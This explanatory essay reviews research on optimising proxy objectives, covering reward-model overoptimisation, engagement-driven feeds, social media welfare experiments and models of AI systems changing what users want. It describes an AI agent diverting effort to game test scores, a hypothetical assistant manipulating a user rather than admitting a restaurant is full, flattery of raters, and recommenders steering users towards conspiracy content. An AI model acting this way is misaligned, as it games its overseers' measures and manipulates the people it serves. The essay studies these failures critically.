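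*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the example of a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. Since attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. If the feed starts with 3 each of revenue and quality and 6.4 each of diversity and well-being, the total is 18.8. The best allocation is 5 of each, which makes 20. A system that maximises only revenue and quality may raise the total at first by moving towards that allocation, but it then goes past it and ends with 7.1 each of revenue and quality and no diversity or well-being, for a total of 14.1.

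Their main theorem describes when such losses have no limit. A person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it cannot fall. A machine maximises a fixed objective that increases with some of the attributes and ignores at least one. Under one further condition, the person's utility eventually falls below any chosen level if the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough.

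The further condition is that, for every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states with utility at least *u* is compact. Roughly, this means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or leaves utility below *u*. The natural reason for this is diminishing returns. The tenth hour of television adds less than the first, while each further hour of lost sleep does more harm.

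The proof starts with the state that scores highest on the machine's objective among all the states that the person would accept. If the machine slightly lowers an omitted attribute and spends the freed resources on one that the objective includes, the score rises. The machine's best state must therefore be outside the set that the person would accept.

The theorem depends on each of its assumptions. If the floor is high, the loss is bounded, as in the feed, where nothing can fall below zero. If returns never diminish, gains in one attribute may make up for losses in others. If the machine can leave the omitted attributes as they are, the conflict disappears, and raising a well-chosen objective improves the person's life. The theorem also assumes that nobody changes the objective along the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can keep benefiting if they revise it often enough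 and the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly.

For an app that competes for someone's time, the shared resource is the hours in the day. More time on the app means less for something else, and diminishing returns seem likely for most of what people do. The assumption about floors is more doubtful, because someone who has lost enough sleep will put the phone down. An app may therefore do real damage without coming close to the theorem's unlimited loss.

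The contested resource can also be the machine's own effort. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) presents an economic model in which an AI agent divides a fixed computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score. For example, a programming agent might spend its capacity on passing performance tests instead of delivering the software. One assumption is that each further gain in apparent achievement takes more capacity than the last.

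### How much must the objective contain?

The objective of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine includes only some of what matters. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider how much an objective would have to contain for a very capable machine to pursue it safely. They compare two robots. One has had no training, so it probably just falls over. The other is superintelligent and maximises an arbitrary function of its camera input, so it may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The superintelligent robot is much worse than the useless one because it is competent.

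They prove that a safe objective must contain at least

(1/p) × D

bits of information about what people want. Here *p* is the highest chance that a capable machine could bring about any one particular outcome, and *D* grows as good outcomes become rarer. The machine needs to know about many good outcomes because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

The size of the bound depends heavily on the numbers assumed. In their simplest case, suppose that one outcome in 1,000 is good, that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and that the designers want at least even odds of a good result. The bound is then about 4 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least about 4 million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues arrive at millions or billions of terabytes because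 they treat an outcome as the whole future record of a machine's work, and specifying even one acceptable record could take terabytes.

The main theorem also assumes that the machine can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. People's preferences aren't like that, since someone who hates one long power cut will hate the next one too. A second version of the theorem allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information required is still enormous, but their argument only works if similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. The theorem seems much more convincing as a description of how a fixed objective could fail than as an estimate of how much information a real one needs. Marklund and colleagues also show that the same imperfect objective can be useful if something limits how hard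 the machine pursues it.

### Overoptimised reward models

OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

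They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, much as in the selection example. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from where they started, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and called its square root *d*. The gold score *R*, counted from its starting level, followed

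R = d(α − βd) for best-of-*n*, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the gold score is back where it began. Any further optimisation leaves the answers worse than if there had been none. The researchers fitted the best-of-*n* formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

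Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in the gold score to the extremal form. If longer answers are better throughout the training comparisons, for example, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers longer than any in those comparisons. Bell-curve noise cannot explain the fall, because it would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the fall was gentler.

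*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem.

More recent work has looked at how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

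√min(log M, K),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developers allow. If the allowed divergence is to grow in step with log *M*, doubling it means squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 1,000 to a million. Even then, the gain rises by only about 41 per cent. Aouad and colleagues compare the whole process to choosing among independent bell-curve draws with the help of noisy comparisons. Their theory puts a ceiling on the gain but does not by itself predict a fall, so the harm still needs another explanation, such as the extremal form.

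All these experiments measure the gap between a proxy and another model that stands in for people. Gao and colleagues point out a second gap, between what raters choose and what they actually want, which such experiments cannot measure. A chatbot that flattered its raters could score well even on a perfect model of their ratings.

### Images beyond the natural range

Experiments on vision give more direct evidence that optimisers can find superstimuli, at least for single brain cells. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network Reveals Coding Principles and Neuronal Preferences*, recorded from neurons in macaque monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. A neural network turned lists of numbers into pictures. An algorithm kept the lists whose pictures made a neuron fire most, combined and altered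 them, and tested the new lists in the same way. After many rounds, the pictures often drove the neuron harder than any of a large set of natural images. Some looked like distorted fragments of faces. Like the meal-kit software, the algorithm kept whatever scored better, without using any model of what the neuron responded to.

In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) instead designed images in advance, using a computer model of the visual system to predict which images would most excite particular sites in area V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing. They then showed the images to monkeys. At most sites, the images produced a stronger response than any of the natural images had, typically by around 40 per cent.

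Small changes to a photograph can alter what people report seeing. In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) designed such changes using neural networks trained to resist misleading alterations to images. People often placed the altered photographs in a different category, which the researchers could choose beforehand. Changes of the same size designed using an ordinary network had little effect, so the result depended on having a model that responds to images roughly as people do.

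Related methods can also help people. In *L-WISE* (2025), Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues used such a network to choose and enhance training images for novices learning to classify unfamiliar pictures. The novices then did better on ordinary, unenhanced pictures.

The experiments show that an algorithm with a measurable response and enough attempts can find images that drive a visual neuron more strongly than natural images do. That is a long way from changing someone's life, because a neuron's firing rate is not pleasure, and briefly seeing a dog as a bird is not a desire or a habit. Neither monkey study tested whether the animals would seek out the images or give up food for them, as Olds's rats did for electric current. Commercial systems have a much cruder signal of how a person responds than an electrode in the visual cortex, but they can collect it from the same person every day for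 years.

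## Why do people spend hours on feeds they say do them little good?

People who use social media average more than two hours a day on it, and many would like to spend less. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a survey of about 2,000 American adults. Some 40 per cent wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, and 42 per cent did not want to change it.

One explanation is that companies that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer, whether or not those people benefit. But Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that people could spend hours to little benefit even on a platform run solely for their welfare, if its operators inferred what users want from what they do.

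### The host who refills the bowl

One example is a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without thinking about it. A kind host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest would rather the host moved it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The host is relying on what economists call revealed preference, the assumption that people's choices show what they want.

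To model the guest's problem, Kleinberg and colleagues divide a user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 is reflective and looks ahead, and the researchers count its benefit as the user's real benefit. The division resembles the one between "wanting" and "liking" in Berridge's rats, but it comes from economists' work on temptation and doesn't depend on any claim about the brain.

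The user sees one item after another. Each item has a chance *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user carries on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. It gets an average value *v* from each item while it is interested. After each item there is a chance *q* that its interest continues, and once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it. Every item also takes time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere.

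A session therefore has two parts. In the first, the reflective self is still interested and gains *v* − *W* per item. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. That takes p/(1 − p) further items on average, and each of them costs *W*. Adding the two parts gives

average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p), and

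average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p).

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self foresees this and the user never opens the app.

If *q* is 0.9, *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1, the first part lasts ten items and brings a net benefit of 5, and everything else depends on *p*.

| Chance that impulse continues the session (*p*) | Items after the user has had enough | Items in total | Net benefit |
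|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 19 | −4, so the user stays away |

The user breaks even when *p* is five-sixths and the session is 15 items long. If a platform kept making its content harder to put down, sessions would lengthen to 15 items, and then the user would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit. They suggest that this is why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

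The platform is run with good intentions, but its only data is the length of each session. Suppose that sessions grow from 11 items to 14. If the cause is a rise in *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, the user's benefit has fallen from 4 to 1. But sessions would also grow to 14 items if *p* stayed at 0.5 and *q* rose to about 0.92 because the content held the user's genuine interest for longer, and the benefit would then have risen to 5.5.

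In this model nobody does worse, on average, than if they had stayed away, because the reflective self correctly predicts what a visit will be like. So the model can explain why people spend hours on something that does them little good, but not how a feed could leave them worse off overall. That happens only if something else goes wrong. People might misjudge how long they will stay, or arrive without deciding to, for example by opening a video a friend has sent. Staying away might also have become unpleasant because everyone they know is on the app.

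The model also leaves out habit formation and content that adapts during a session. It treats the reflective self as right in every disagreement, although someone who plans to read about history and ends up watching comedy might have needed the comedy.

### When longer sessions are a good sign

A platform controls *p*, *q* and *v* only indirectly, through choices such as a video's topic or length. Each choice gives some combination of the three, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the content manifold. Whether engagement is a good guide to benefit depends on the shape of this set.

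If the platform can only make its content better, so that *v* and *q* rise and *p* stays at zero, longer sessions always mean happier users. If it can only make its content more "moreish", their word for a high *p*, longer sessions mean less benefit. More realistically, content that is hard to put down is often also more enjoyable. Suppose that *q* is still 0.9 and *W* is 1, but *v* now rises with *p*, from 1.5 when *p* is 0 to nearly 2.5 as *p* approaches 1. Engagement and benefit both rise at first, until benefit peaks at about 9.7 when *p* is 0.68 and sessions last about 12 items. After that, sessions keep getting longer while benefit falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.93 and sessions last about 24 items. A platform that stopped at 12 items would have nearly doubled the original benefit of 5, but it couldn't identify that point from its data on session length.

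They also prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial for only two reasons. One is that the most engaging content is more moreish. The other is that it holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos on something that one short video could have explained. The second problem can arise even for someone with perfect self-control. If none of the content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit.

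The number of suggestions on the screen matters too. If an app shows five suggested videos and each has a 20 per cent chance of appealing to the impulsive self, the chance that at least one does is 67 per cent. A longer list also gives the reflective self a better chance of finding something worthwhile, so adding suggestions can help or harm.

A platform could learn what kind of content it has by measuring more than session length. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably becoming harder to stop consuming. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, impulse was probably keeping them there.

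### A simulated world of half-met needs

The platform in that model picks from content that already exists. In *Machine Love*, the AI researcher Lehman (2023) simulated a process that creates new superstimuli. A simple simulated person lives on an eight-by-eight grid and has five needs from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy: physical needs such as shelter, then safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation (fulfilling one's potential). Some squares meet one of these needs. The simulated person always goes to the most attractive square it remembers for its lowest unmet need, and stays there until that need is fully met or a lower one has run out.

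Each need has a level between 0 and 100, which drops by 1 at every step. An ordinary square restores 7 per step. In a first experiment, Lehman added squares for belonging that were more attractive than the ordinary ones but restored less, in one version only a quarter as much. After the usual drop, an ordinary square raises belonging by 6 per step, so going from empty to full takes about 17 steps. A quarter-strength square raises it by 0.75 per step, so the same climb takes about 133 steps. But shelter goes from full to empty in 100 steps, so the agent has to leave before belonging is full, and it rarely gets as far as esteem. Over 40 runs, the agent met fewer needs on average when the added squares were weaker.

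In the second experiment, the bad squares came from a genetic algorithm, the kind of search that evolved pictures for monkeys' neurons. The added squares started out as good as the ordinary ones. The algorithm could change how many squares of each kind there were, and how attractive the added ones were and how much they restored. When it selected grids for engagement, it produced many very attractive squares that barely met the need for belonging. It also kept plenty of squares for the lower needs, so the agent could meet those quickly and return to the attractive ones. The agent met 2.38 of its five needs on average, compared with 3.40 when the algorithm selected for the number of needs met. As in the mixed example from Kleinberg and colleagues, engagement and well-being rose together for a while before they diverged.

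Lehman calls the results "intuitive, given the assumptions", and they follow almost directly from how he set up the grid. The agent judges squares by their attractiveness and never learns from the ones that fail to satisfy it, while the algorithm can make a square more attractive without making it more nourishing. Under these assumptions, any search that rewards time spent will eventually find squares that attract without satisfying. As with the meal-kit software, no one had to design the superstimulus, but the simulation doesn't show whether real feeds work this way. Unlike the agent, a person who notices that an evening of scrolling has left them just as lonely can ring a friend instead.

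### Would people rather scroll less?

The survey of 2,000 Americans was part of an experiment, reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), that tested whether people act on what they notice. In 2020, the participants installed an app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Economists usually define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today makes a person want it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem, where people use something more than they would have chosen for themselves in advance. The experiment had a treatment for each.

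To test for habits, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. After the payments stopped, these participants still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that.

In one experiment testing for self-control problems, some participants could set a daily limit for each app, which took effect the next day and which most of them could not immediately override. Although nobody was paid to set a limit, 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three more weeks of access to the limits. This is hard to explain if the time they spend already reflects what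 they want, because someone happy with an hour of Instagram a day would have no reason to pay for a tool that cuts them off.

Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less in the long run, a fall of 31 per cent. This is more than twice the 22-minute measured effect of the limits because the model adds the effect of habit, with each day's overuse increasing the next day's demand. The measured effect is close to the raw data, but the model's estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how demand responds to price. Most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave larger effects.

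An app can be worth having even when a third of its use is unwanted. In the worked example with *p* at 0.8, 4 of the 14 items, or 29 per cent, come after the user has had enough, but the user is still slightly better off for having visited. The closeness of the two percentages is a coincidence, but dollar estimates for real users also suggest that an app can be worth having despite unwanted use. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across all American users. They cite estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users.

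Participants in the experiment underestimated their future use by only about 4 per cent, which is not far from the perfect foresight that Kleinberg and colleagues assume. They also predicted quite accurately that cutting down for three weeks would make them use the apps less afterwards. But foreseeing a habit apparently does little to stop people from keeping it up. People who learned three weeks ahead that payments were coming had a reason to start weakening the habit early, and they did so only about 12 per cent as much as a fully forward-looking person would have.

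The effect varied widely between people. In the model's estimates, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The participants were volunteers recruited through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram in the first months of the pandemic, and when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, the estimated effect rose. But the surveys guided people through setting their limits, and the researchers expect that just offering the feature would have had less effect. Short-form video has also grown a great deal since 2020, so the figures may now be too high or too low.

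### Four weeks without Facebook

People can use something more than they would like without being unhappier for it. To measure the effect on happiness, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Those users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised. They also reported greater well-being, and still used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

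The improvement in well-being was 0.09 standard deviations. If well-being follows a bell curve, this would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Allcott and colleagues found the same improvement in people they had paid to cut down, and a statistically insignificant 0.04 in those who could set limits. They estimate that 0.09 is between 25 and 40 per cent of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help therapy. In a larger deactivation study published in 2025, an extra five weeks without Facebook or Instagram improved a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations.

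The improvement among people paid to cut down came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. The effects on happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance. This fits the idea that much of the time on these apps is neither very pleasant nor very harmful, but displaces something a little better.

The 2018 experiment also casts doubt on the usual way of measuring what Facebook is worth. Economists ask people how much they would have to be paid to give something up, then add up the answers. Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media* reports that, by this method, four weeks of Facebook were worth $31 billion to 172 million users, or about $180 each. But after four weeks away, people asked for less money to stay away longer. Perhaps they had learned that they didn't miss Facebook much, and had overvalued it before.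 Or perhaps the habit had weakened, and part of the original price had been compensation for the discomfort of breaking it. Either way, the method overstates how much good Facebook was doing them.

### What Twitter's algorithm picked

Neither experiment separates the effect of the ranking algorithm from the effect of having an account. Someone with an angry feed may have chosen to follow angry people. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, dealt with this by comparing two versions of the same person's feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect two sets of tweets for each user: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user about every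 tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They made readers angrier but also slightly happier, and left them with a lower opinion of the other political side. Overall, readers liked the algorithm's selection slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18.

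Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks their feed. So for tweets in general, the algorithm increased time on the site and raised satisfaction very slightly. But the political tweets it chose were ones people said they would rather not see. In the party example, political tweets look more like the chips, and the rest might barely count as salad.

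The comparison has limits. A person could be glad to have seen every tweet and still regret spending an hour on them, and asking about individual tweets would not reveal this. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole, and they answered questions about twenty tweets in a row, which people don't do when they normally read a feed. The algorithm may also have shaped the comparison feed, because people tend to follow accounts it has shown them and to write the kind of tweet it promotes. In that case, its full effect would be larger than the measured one. On lasting effects, Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms that lasted up to three months and found no significant change in how hostile people felt towards the other political side.

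When the researchers re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted, the feed became less angry, mostly because the new ranking dropped tweets from political opponents. So asking people what they want is not a complete answer either.

### When everyone else is on it

All of these studies look at one person's choices while everyone else's stay the same. That leaves out a reason people might use something that makes them worse off, which is that their friends use it. A student whose friends make plans on Instagram would lose touch with them if she quit alone, but might lose nothing if they all quit together.

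Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with American college students who used TikTok and Instagram, in experiments where their answers could have real consequences. According to an early brief with the same title, users would have to be paid $59 to leave TikTok if others stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would pay $28 for everyone, including them, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Much of the $59 seems to be compensation for being the only one without TikTok, though the usual method would count the full amount as a benefit of the app.

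Students who had no account would also pay $67 to have others deactivate TikTok and $39 to have them deactivate Instagram, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study. Once the researchers counted these effects on people outside the platform, 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users were worse off than if the platforms had never existed. The newsletter *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* gives 60 and 46 per cent from another version of the paper, so the exact shares depend on details of the analysis. The published paper still finds that both platforms have positive value by the standard measure but negative value once the calculation includes the harm to people who stay off them.

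The earlier arithmetic can show how such a trap works. When *p* is 0.9 and a session lasts 19 items, the user gets a total of 15 from it, before subtracting the value of the time. If the time each item takes would be worth 1 elsewhere, the user could get 19 by staying away, and does so. Now suppose that the user's friends have moved onto the app, and that time elsewhere is worth only 0.7. Staying away now brings about 13, so the user does better by logging on and getting 15. Nobody has misjudged anything, but the user would have had 19 if nobody had joined.

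Self-control problems can make such a trap worse. Allcott and colleagues point out that if one person's overuse makes it harder for others to stay off, the others' use rises too, and habit then keeps it high. Their 31 per cent estimate does not include this effect.

The evidence for the trap comes from students, who may be more exposed to this kind of pressure than most adults. Someone who would pay to have everybody leave TikTok may also be thinking of what they believe it does to other people, as well as of their own social life. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) still consider the evidence strong enough to draw lessons for policy.

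### How much harm?

Sceptics have good reason to object to the word "addiction". The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual recognises gambling disorder but not social media addiction, and researchers disagree about how to define it. Survey scales can also count ordinary behaviour as a symptom, which makes it hard to tell who has a problem. In the 2020 experiment, 84 per cent of participants often or always showed at least one sign of "moderate" addiction, but the most common sign was checking the phone on waking, which over 70 per cent of them did. Anyone who uses a phone as an alarm clock might do the same.

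The behavioural evidence avoids some of this, because it rests on what people did when offered a limit. But it assumes that the plans people make in advance are a better guide to their interests than what they do in the moment. That seems reasonable for someone who lies awake scrolling and regrets it the next day, but less obviously so for someone who feels they ought to use their phone less because everyone says so.

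The average effects on well-being are also small, and most people in the 2020 experiment thought their phone made their life better, while only 19 per cent thought it made their life worse. But the average includes many people with little to gain from cutting down. Allcott and colleagues found that both treatments did more for people who had already wanted to reduce their use. Participants in deactivation experiments also mostly left while their friends stayed, so they gave up whatever they valued about the platform and kept most of the disadvantages of living among people who use it. If Bursztyn and colleagues are right, reducing social media use across society might improve well-being by more than these experiments suggest.

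Estimates that put the benefits at up to $300 billion a year mostly come from asking people how much money they would accept to give up a platform. This method assumes that their answers reflect what is good for them, which the models and the 2018 experiment call into question. Still, nobody has shown that correcting for this would bring the total for adults below zero, and people do use the platforms to keep in touch with distant relatives, find others who share a rare illness or interest, and watch things that make them laugh.

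The evidence is fairly strong that a large minority of adults use these apps more than they would choose to, but much weaker that the apps make the typical adult noticeably unhappy. The evidence is most limited for teenagers, the group people worry about most. The 2020 experiment included nobody under 18, and teenagers may form habits more easily than adults and be less aware of it. They may also get more out of social media than adults do, for instance when they can't find people like themselves nearby.

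Knowing how much harm feeds do in total would still not show which features cause it. Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that people would choose to do without if they decided in advance from features that are simply entertaining. Both kinds increase the time people spend, so a company cannot tell them apart by comparing time spent on two versions of its app. Courts now have to tell them apart, because thousands of lawsuits claim that platforms made their products addictive on purpose.

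## When does it pay a system to change what a person wants?

A feed can, without changing what someone likes, keep them scrolling after they have had enough. But over months, what people see and hear changes their tastes, and some tastes are much easier to satisfy than others. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a system built only to satisfy people's future preferences will tend to steer them towards preferences it can easily satisfy.

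Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, gave a hypothetical example in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). A user asks an assistant to book a table at a restaurant that is full. Instead of saying so, the assistant persuades the user that they would rather eat somewhere else, books a table there and gets a thumbs-up. The harm is slight, and a friend might do the same. But the assistant gets the same thumbs-up whether it finds what the user wants or changes what the user wants, so training on thumbs-ups encourages both.

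### A model in which preferences can change

The standard mathematical model of a machine that makes decisions, the Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function, so it has no way to represent a person who changes their mind. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a paper that Russell and Dragan co-wrote, extend it to a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

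⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

*S* is the set of possible states of the outside world, and *A* is the set of actions the system can take. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person can be in. Each cognitive state θ covers everything about the person that affects how they judge the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and moods. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action *a* when it takes the world from state *s* to state *s′*. *T* gives the probability of each possible next state of the world and the person, given their present states and the system's action.

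Because the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, θ, the same person can score the same action differently at different times. A person in one state can also judge an action taken when they are in another. While sober, for example, someone might judge how a bartender should treat them when they are drunk. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy, or rule for choosing actions, is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

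They define influence by comparison with a system that does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it makes the person's cognitive state develop differently from how it would have developed without the system's intervention. In symbols, for every optimal policy π*,

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | doing nothing),

where *H* is the horizon, the number of steps whose reward the system takes into account. The definition includes side effects. If the most entertaining videos happen to make viewers more cynical, there is an influence incentive even if cynicism adds nothing to the score.

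Both definitions require the modeller to make judgments. It is unclear what "doing nothing" means for a feed, which has to show something. It is also unclear whether no longer wanting breakfast after eating it counts as a changed preference. Carroll and colleagues think it usually doesn't, but point out that current methods for learning what people want mix passing states like hunger with lasting values.

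### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example has one person, Bob, and a system that can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then stops, he goes back to his original self. He scores the two actions differently depending on which state he is in.

| Action | Score by Bob's original preferences | Score by his changed preferences |
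|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |

The original Bob never wants to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, whereas Bob the conspiracy theorist always wants to see it, even if he later stops being one. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system adds up Bob's scores, each given from his cognitive state at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective. They argue that a recommender roughly maximises it when it uses reinforcement learning to get as many clicks as possible, since each click depends on the user's state at that moment. The original Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100, and the changed Bob scores each later one at +100. Over *H* steps, constant influence therefore gives a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), while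 constant inaction gives 10H.

With a horizon of two steps, influence brings 0 and inaction 20. With three, influence brings 100 and inaction 30, and the gap widens with every further step. So influence is optimal for any horizon above two. (A table in the paper's appendix lists it as optimal at every horizon, but that doesn't fit these scores.)

The result depends on numbers that the researchers chose, though less than one might expect. If the original Bob hated the idea ten times as much, scoring the first step at −1,000, influence would still be optimal from 13 steps on. Since he knows how long it will last, he could inflate his score enough to outweigh everything that follows. But if he is allowed to do that, so is the changed Bob, and neither has a reason to stop.

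Adding the scores up also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs. This assumption matters in another of the paper's examples, where a person originally gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for an act of influence. After the influence, they give 25 for being left alone and 20 for more influence. Both versions of the person would rather the system did nothing. Yet over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50 points, while influencing the person at every step but the last earns 185. The system gains only because the person has started giving higher marks for everything. If the higher marks reflect greater enjoyment, someone might defend the influence, which raises the question of whether changed preferences count for welfare. Carroll and colleagues think that a system should respect a judgement that both versions share.

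The same numbers can also describe a case in which influence seems welcome. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she would want the nudges even when she is tired. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories in Bob's case, but a formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases alike.

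### How the horizon matters

A theorem in the same paper extends the result beyond Bob's case. It covers finite situations in which nothing happens by chance, the person has two possible cognitive states, only a particular action can move them from the original state to the changed one, and they never change back. Let r₀ be the highest average score per step the system can get in the long run without changing the person, and r₁ the average it can get after changing them. If r₁ is greater than r₀, then for a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person.

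The proof works because the loss from changing someone is fixed, while the gain grows with time. If the meal-kit company's customers rate their dinners 7 out of 10 on average, moving them to sweeter food might lower their ratings to 6 for 50 dinners while they get used to it, then raise them to 8. The change loses 50 points in total and then gains one point per dinner, so it gives a higher total rating over any horizon of more than 100 dinners. If the later ratings were only 7.1, the total would still be higher over any horizon of more than 550 dinners.

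The theorem does not establish how long the horizon must be in practice, or that a system would discover the opportunity. It applies even to changes that most people would welcome. For example, a music service that gradually taught its users to love opera would satisfy the condition if opera lovers gave higher ratings. The theorem does not cover Bob, because he can change back, but the arithmetic in his case is much the same.

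A short horizon can limit a system's influence on what people want, though it doesn't necessarily make the system safe. A system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to accept −100 from Bob today in order to get +100 tomorrow. A short horizon also prevents a system from learning some kinds of influence. If making someone dependent on an app takes 30 steps, a system that learns from ten-step episodes can never complete the process in training, so it can't learn there that doing so increases its reward.

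Planning further ahead can make a system less likely to change a user for the worse, as it does with clickbait. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a user who trusts a site's recommendations responds more strongly to clickbait than to ordinary news, but clickbait leaves the user disillusioned with the site, and a disillusioned user brings in less reward. A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait because the loss comes later, while one that always looks at least two steps ahead chooses news. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason, and Carroll and colleagues report that the attempt succeeded.

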